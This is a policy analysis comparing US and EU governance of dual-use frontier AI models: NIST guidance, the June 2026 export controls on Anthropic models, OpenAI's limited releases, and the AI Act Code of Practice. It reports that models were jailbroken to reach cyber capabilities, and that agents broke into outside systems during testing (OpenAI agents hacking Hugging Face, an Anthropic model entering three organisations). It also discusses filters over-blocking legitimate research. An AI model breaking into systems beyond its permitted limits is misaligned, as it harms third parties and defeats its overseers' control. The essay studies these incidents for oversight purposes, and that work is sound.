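The nearest AI equivalent of the scientist's risk-benefit assessment is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a voluntary draft guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Before training a model, a developer lists the people who might misuse it and the steps they would have to complete. For each case, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, given the tools those people already have. The draft recommends starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more intensive ones if the results are inconclusive or worrying. It also cautions that an apparent danger on a low-resource benchmark may disappear under realistic conditions.

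When choosing safeguards, the developer should consider the costs and benefits of each measure. It should also revisit its plans when its tolerance for risk changes, for example because of "increases in expected benefits". The developer can therefore justify accepting more risk from a more useful model.

A single score for a dual-use capability can support both more caution and less. If a new model is much better at finding software flaws, that is a reason both to strengthen safeguards and to tolerate more risk. Under the draft, the developer decides which reason matters more, even though it profits from the release. In the life sciences, the funding agency makes that judgement.

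### The order of June 2

The June 2, 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the government a role in this judgement for cybersecurity. It directed officials to create classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

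The order gives weight to the benefits for defenders. Early access is meant to strengthen critical infrastructure, and officials must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defence. But the classified tests cover only cyber capabilities. The order has no similar process for biology and no provision for scientists' need for access.

### Two models withdrawn and one held back

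Ten days later, before the framework existed, the Commerce Department issued a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This included the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

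The government reportedly restricted the models because an American company had told senior officials that researchers could jailbreak them, bypassing their safeguards to reach their full cyber capabilities, including writing exploits for unknown flaws. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

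A jailbreak is evidence about access to a model's capabilities, not about how strong those capabilities are. Its importance depends on how much effort it took, how reliably it worked and whether other available models gave similar help, none of which is public. OpenAI expects some widely reusable jailbreaks to exist for any model like Astra, so a rule requiring withdrawal after any jailbreak would eventually lead to the withdrawal of every such model.

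On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Defenders in other countries, some of whom Anthropic had invited into Project Glasswing that month, had to wait longer. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic planned to restore access the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the decision to extra safeguards, but according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it wasn't immediately clear what had persuaded officials.

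Also on June 26, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company had not planned any restriction until the White House asked for one, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. OpenAI complied but objected to making such an arrangement "the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports.

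In the system card it published on July 9, OpenAI rated the models High but not Critical in cybersecurity, because they could find flaws and parts of exploits but couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. OpenAI argued that broad access would make people safer, since the models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. Whether officials accepted that argument is unknown.

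| Action | Test results known to have been used | What the government disclosed | Were benefits weighed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of June 2 | None (it created classified cyber tests) | The order's full text | For defenders, yes; not for scientists |
| Export controls of June 12 | None (a reported jailbreak) | It did not publish the letter | No sign at first; some US defenders exempted after two weeks |
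| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | None identified, though OpenAI previewed the models' capabilities to officials | No known criteria or results | Unknown; selected partners got access first |

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* is the source for the June 12 entry on disclosure. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

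More review might have produced a better decision. In the invented release decision from the discussion of company frameworks, if a jailbreak let all ten people with harmful intent through the safeguards instead of one, the chance of a catastrophe would rise to 1 in 1,000 a year, while legitimate users would still gain $900 million a year. Shutting the model off for 19 days would give up about $47 million of benefit to avoid about $26 million of expected harm. Trusted access for those 19 days would keep about $10 million of the benefit and leave only about $0.3 million of expected harm.

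Someone who weighed benefits against harms would have left this model up, while someone who capped the risk at 1 in 50,000 a year would have moved it to trusted access. Neither would have shut it off for everyone, though a shutdown could be right if the jailbreak added far more to each attacker's chance of success. A reviewer could have considered a narrower measure, such as the exemption for defenders, on the first day.

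### Is this licensing?

Critics on both the right and the left say the Trump administration has created a licensing system in practice. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order, despite its wording, set up a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

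*White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) quotes a White House post denying that the administration was conducting oversight of AI models. The executive order rules out any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Just Security points out that the president couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress.

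The critics are right about June. Anthropic's models needed an export licence. OpenAI faced only a request, but refusing would have been seriously risky while a rival's best public model was offline by government order. As the administration says, no general rule requires developers to get approval. But this may be worse for developers than a formal system, which would normally have published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal.

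Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based" in comments PYMNTS relayed from Politico. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* similarly describes company-by-company interventions without clear rules. The government reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. In November 2026, the government was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

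Some secrecy is justified, because developers could train their models on published test questions. But the government could publish its thresholds and the reasons for its decisions without releasing the questions. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish an export control defining the technical features of the models that concern it. This would give developers some idea of which models might be restricted, which they now have little basis for predicting. GPT-5.6 began with a restricted release in June, while Astra, which OpenAI rated a level higher, was released to the public in September. Better safeguards may explain the difference, but the public record doesn't show whether they do.

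The legal basis for the June controls is also uncertain. The Commerce Department had concluded in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the controls.

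### The September accord

On September 29, the government turned to voluntary commitments from companies under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

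The auditors will therefore be in place a month before the standards. The accord isn't known to be based on any test results, and the reported commitments don't include weighing benefits. Still, regular audits could provide something the June interventions lacked if the auditors can examine how a company reached a release decision and publish their findings.

### Can the review of experiments work for models?

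Reviewers can assess an experiment because its scope is limited. They know the question, the pathogen, the laboratory and the people, and they can compare the expected knowledge with a fairly short list of things that could go wrong. The effects of GPT-5.6, by contrast, depend on what millions of people ask it to do. A panel that tried to weigh all those effects would have to guess how many users want to cause harm and how much the model helps them, as companies already do.

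Reviews of experiments are also slow, since both the 2024 and 2026 policies allow about 90 days for them. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 in November, so it never went 90 days without a major release. A review that long would delay each model until its successor was nearly ready.

Some parts of the method would still transfer. It identifies research by its likely outcomes, which resembles the proposal by Pannu and colleagues to test biological models for a short list of dangerous capabilities. A panel could also ask whether a narrower release would provide most of the benefit at less risk, as the 2024 panels had to ask about safer experiments, and it could answer without putting a value on everything a model does. Requiring reviewers from outside the unit that has a stake in the decision would improve on both Commerce's unreviewed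 letter and a chief executive's approval of his own company's product.

Enforcement is harder to transfer to AI because the research rules are conditions on federal funding. The government can only encourage private laboratories without that funding to follow the rules, and it concedes that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require legislation. AI developers don't depend on research grants, which helps explain why the Commerce Department used export controls.

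Case-by-case review probably fits AI best when someone asks for a less restricted model. A university committee that has examined a virologist's project knows much more about her purpose than a classifier can detect from one question. Every institution with federal life-science funding must have such a committee by mid-January 2027. Anthropic or OpenAI could accept the committee's approval as evidence for giving her access, limited to that project and its staff. But the committees would first need to learn to judge what a model adds to an experiment, and the 2026 policy does little to prepare them for that.

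## European Union: accepting or rejecting a risk under the AI Act

The US government used export controls to restrict AI models in June, but the European Union has a law written for AI models, the AI Act. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are risks that come specifically from the most capable models, significantly affect the EU market and can spread widely.

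The Act states these duties in general terms, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

It is less clear whether the duties cover specialised biology models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) finds the Act's wording ambiguous and concludes that covering ESM3, a protein model, and similar models would be desirable. For now, the developer of a model like Evo 2 might not have any of the duties described below.

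### From identifying a risk to reporting it

Suppose a new general-purpose model is much better than earlier ones at laboratory troubleshooting. Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, its developer has to do five things:

1. Identify the risk. Every developer must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. It also writes scenarios for how each could happen.
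2. Analyse it. The developer tests the model, looks at what rival models can do, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
3. Set acceptance criteria. For each of the four risks, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability and explains how it will use them to judge whether a risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail.
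4. Decide. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and then assess it again.
5. Report. By the time of release, the developer normally gives a full report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must explain why the risk is acceptable and what would make that explanation stop holding.

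The acceptance criteria go in a written framework, which the developer must finalize at least two weeks before release. By then the developer probably has most of its test results, so it could still choose its criteria after seeing the scores. It can also revise the criteria between models, as Anthropic did when it narrowed CB-2, but the Code requires developers to record how and why they made the change.

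### Can benefits count towards accepting a risk?

Under the Code's central rule, a developer may proceed only if the systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". Neither this rule nor the section on criteria mentions benefits, and the glossary doesn't define "acceptable".

A recital, an introductory clause that helps with interpretation, encourages developers to reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". This supports using a precise filter rather than a crude one, or giving vetted laboratories fuller access, which the Code lists among its example safeguards. It doesn't imply that a more useful model is allowed to carry more risk.

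The Code therefore seems to require a limit on risk but let each developer propose what that limit should be. A company could try to write criteria that tolerate more risk from a model with large medical benefits, much as NIST's draft guidance allows, and the Code doesn't expressly forbid this. But the company would have to justify the criteria to the AI Office, and the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, which leaves little room for weighing benefits.

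The omission also affects what the AI Office learns. The report must describe how well the safeguards resist misuse, but the Code doesn't explicitly require developers to report how many legitimate requests they block. Of BioTIER's two scores, the Office would clearly need only the one for hazardous prompts. A developer could satisfy the Office with a filter that blocks most virology requests, and the report might never mention the legitimate research requests the filter also blocked.

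Greater usefulness can even bring extra duties. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. This requires the new model to score no higher than the old one on quick tests of both general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. Including general capabilities seems sensible, since Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning.

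### A troubleshooting score in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of how the company follows the Code. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. That is a much lower bar than in OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. The new document has three tiers for biological and chemical threats:

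| Tier | What the model can do | One of OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Troubleshoots common failures |
| 2 | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Gives expert-like advice that makes troubleshooting succeed |
| 3 | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | Discovers new agents |

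Troubleshooting appears in both of the lower tiers, so a model's tier depends on how good its advice is and who could use it.

GPT-5.5 is a useful test case because it passed OpenAI's threshold on TroubleshootingBench but scored well below the experts on ProtocolQA. Under the framework, OpenAI decides in advance which scores may indicate a new tier. A score at that level doesn't prove that the model belongs there, so the company also considers experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model, consultations and outside tests before making a "holistic judgment". OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. It treated GPT-5.5 as High capability in biology, and the definition of High closely matches Tier 2.

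OpenAI decides whether to accept a risk based on how much of it remains after safeguards. The company considers the scale and probability of harm and adds a safety margin. If the remaining risk is too high, it won't deploy the model without further measures that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Otherwise it may approve the release and must document why the risk is acceptable. The board of OpenAI Ireland, the company's legal provider in the EU, oversees the process. The framework mentions the benefits of AI in its introduction, but not among the considerations for accepting a risk.

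An outsider can see how GPT-5.5's scores place it in a tier, but not how that tier leads to a decision to accept or reject the risk, because the public summary doesn't state how much risk is acceptable or which safeguards each tier requires. The full version that goes to the AI Office may be more specific.

The Code requires a developer's tiers to include at least one that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's top cyber tier has almost the same wording as its Critical threshold, which GPT-6 Astra met in September. Unless OpenAI has added a higher tier, it has no cyber tier left that the model hasn't reached. GPT-6.2 Astra later beat the UK's hardest test network much faster than GPT-6 Astra had, but the published tiers are too low to reflect that improvement.

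### GovAI on biological risk

The Code gives developers considerable discretion in how they evaluate and report biological risk. In October 2026 the research organisation GovAI examined the results in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*.

GovAI found that evaluations are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. For example, if novices succeed at a task 60% of the time with a model, 30% with today's internet and 20% with the tools of 2021, a company using today's internet as its baseline could correctly report that its model doubles the success rate. Another company with an identical model could correctly report that it triples the rate, using the 2021 tools as its baseline.

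Evaluations have also concentrated on standard public releases and covered trusted-access programmes less consistently, although the risk in those programmes may be quite different. GPT-Rosalind, for example, has no real-time blocking. The Code's definition of a model already includes versions with few safeguards, so developers arguably should be assessing them now.

GovAI is also concerned that the AI Office can see little of how companies monitor and respond to worrying findings, before or after release. The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the developer's model and ten days for a death. But someone could ask a model suspicious questions for months without causing anything that counts as a serious incident.

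GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five areas:

- evaluating the biological risks of trusted access
- setting up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release
- reporting how well safeguards work against misuse
- linking each capability threshold to named responses
- reporting uplift in a standard format

Named responses would fill the gap between tier and safeguards in OpenAI's public summary. Reporting on safeguards will be harder to standardise. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report from June, points out the reason, which is that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Any such standard should include false refusals, or companies will have an incentive to block too much. Some of the recommendations depend on new guidance from the AI Office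 or a revised Code.

GovAI has an interest in the subject. It belongs to a consortium that the AI Office hired to monitor these risks, according to SecureBio (2026). SecureBio is developing biological evaluations for the same project.

### STREAM: what a test report should contain

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers how clearly a company reports a test, not whether the test is any good or whether the company has interpreted it correctly. Several of its items would help a reader judge a dual-use score:

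| What the report should include | What a reader can then judge |
|---|---|
| Results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out | How close the score is to a worrying level |
| Number of questions and runs, with the uncertainty | Whether a rise could be due to chance |
| Exact version tested and which safeguards were on | Whether the score reflects ability or the help users can get |
| Who the human experts were and how they took the test | What "above expert level" means |
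| What would disprove the conclusion, and whether the company registered this in advance | Whether any result could have changed the decision |
| Time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements | Whether the company had time to act on a bad result |

McCaslin and colleagues use OpenAI's rewritten ProtocolQA as an example of a change that outsiders can't follow without good documentation, even though making the questions open-ended can improve the test. The item on disproving a conclusion would also have required Anthropic to answer Mowshowitz's question about what feasibility score would have changed its judgement of Mythos 5.2.

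The standard applies only to tests of dangerous capabilities, which is a weakness when the same skill is also tested as a benefit. A company could follow it for TroubleshootingBench and still leave out the number of questions in Labwork Bench, which OpenAI lists as a beneficial test of much the same skill. The Code is broader because it requires the report to the AI Office to include every test result relevant to understanding a systemic risk, whatever the developer calls the test.

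### The Commission's powers and planned investigations

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if the discussions aren't enough.

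The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can ask for access to a model's weights and source code, and can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Before fining a company, the Commission gives it preliminary findings and at least 21 days to respond. This procedure is clearer than the one the US government gave Anthropic in June. In urgent cases, though, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on a provisional finding, before formal proceedings begin.

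The AI Office will need specialists to use these powers well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff working on general-purpose models by 2030.

The first cases concern break-ins during testing, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model entered the systems of three other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies, according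 to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but some lawyers doubt it. The answer matters for dual-use testing in general, because developers measure dangerous skills by letting models try to use them, often with safeguards off. A broad exemption would leave a model less regulated during these tests, when it may be most dangerous.

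### Hazardous details and outside checks

A detailed test report could help an attacker. A sample question might contain sensitive biology, and an account of how testers got the best performance from a model is partly a guide to doing the same. Attackers can also use a table of refusal rates to choose which model to try first.

A company that interprets its own tests has a conflict of interest, because it profits from the release. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Outsiders can't detect this kind of manipulation or concealment from a headline score.

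Most of what they need is harmless to publish. The number of questions in a test, the experts' qualifications and the fact that the classifiers were off wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. BioTIER, for example, reports models' refusal scores but doesn't name the hazardous theme whose questions most models answered freely. Companies could withhold similar details and publish the rest.

When details are too hazardous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print its statement in their report. Under the Code, companies similarly give the AI Office the full report, with redactions only where national security law requires them, and publish a summary where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. However, they can remove material from the summary to protect commercial secrets as well as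 safety. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* would have preferred full publication with only the dangerous information removed. That would be better for outside scrutiny, and if some commercial secrets have to stay out, companies should at least mark each cut with the reason.

The AI Office shouldn't be the only outside reader, especially while it is short of staff. The Code generally requires independent evaluators too, but a developer can release a model without them if it searched early and couldn't appoint anyone qualified. When evaluators take part, they could publish a short statement that lists the tests they saw and the safeguards that were on, and says whether they agree with the developer's choice of tier. The public could then see where the evaluators and the developer disagreed without seeing the test questions.
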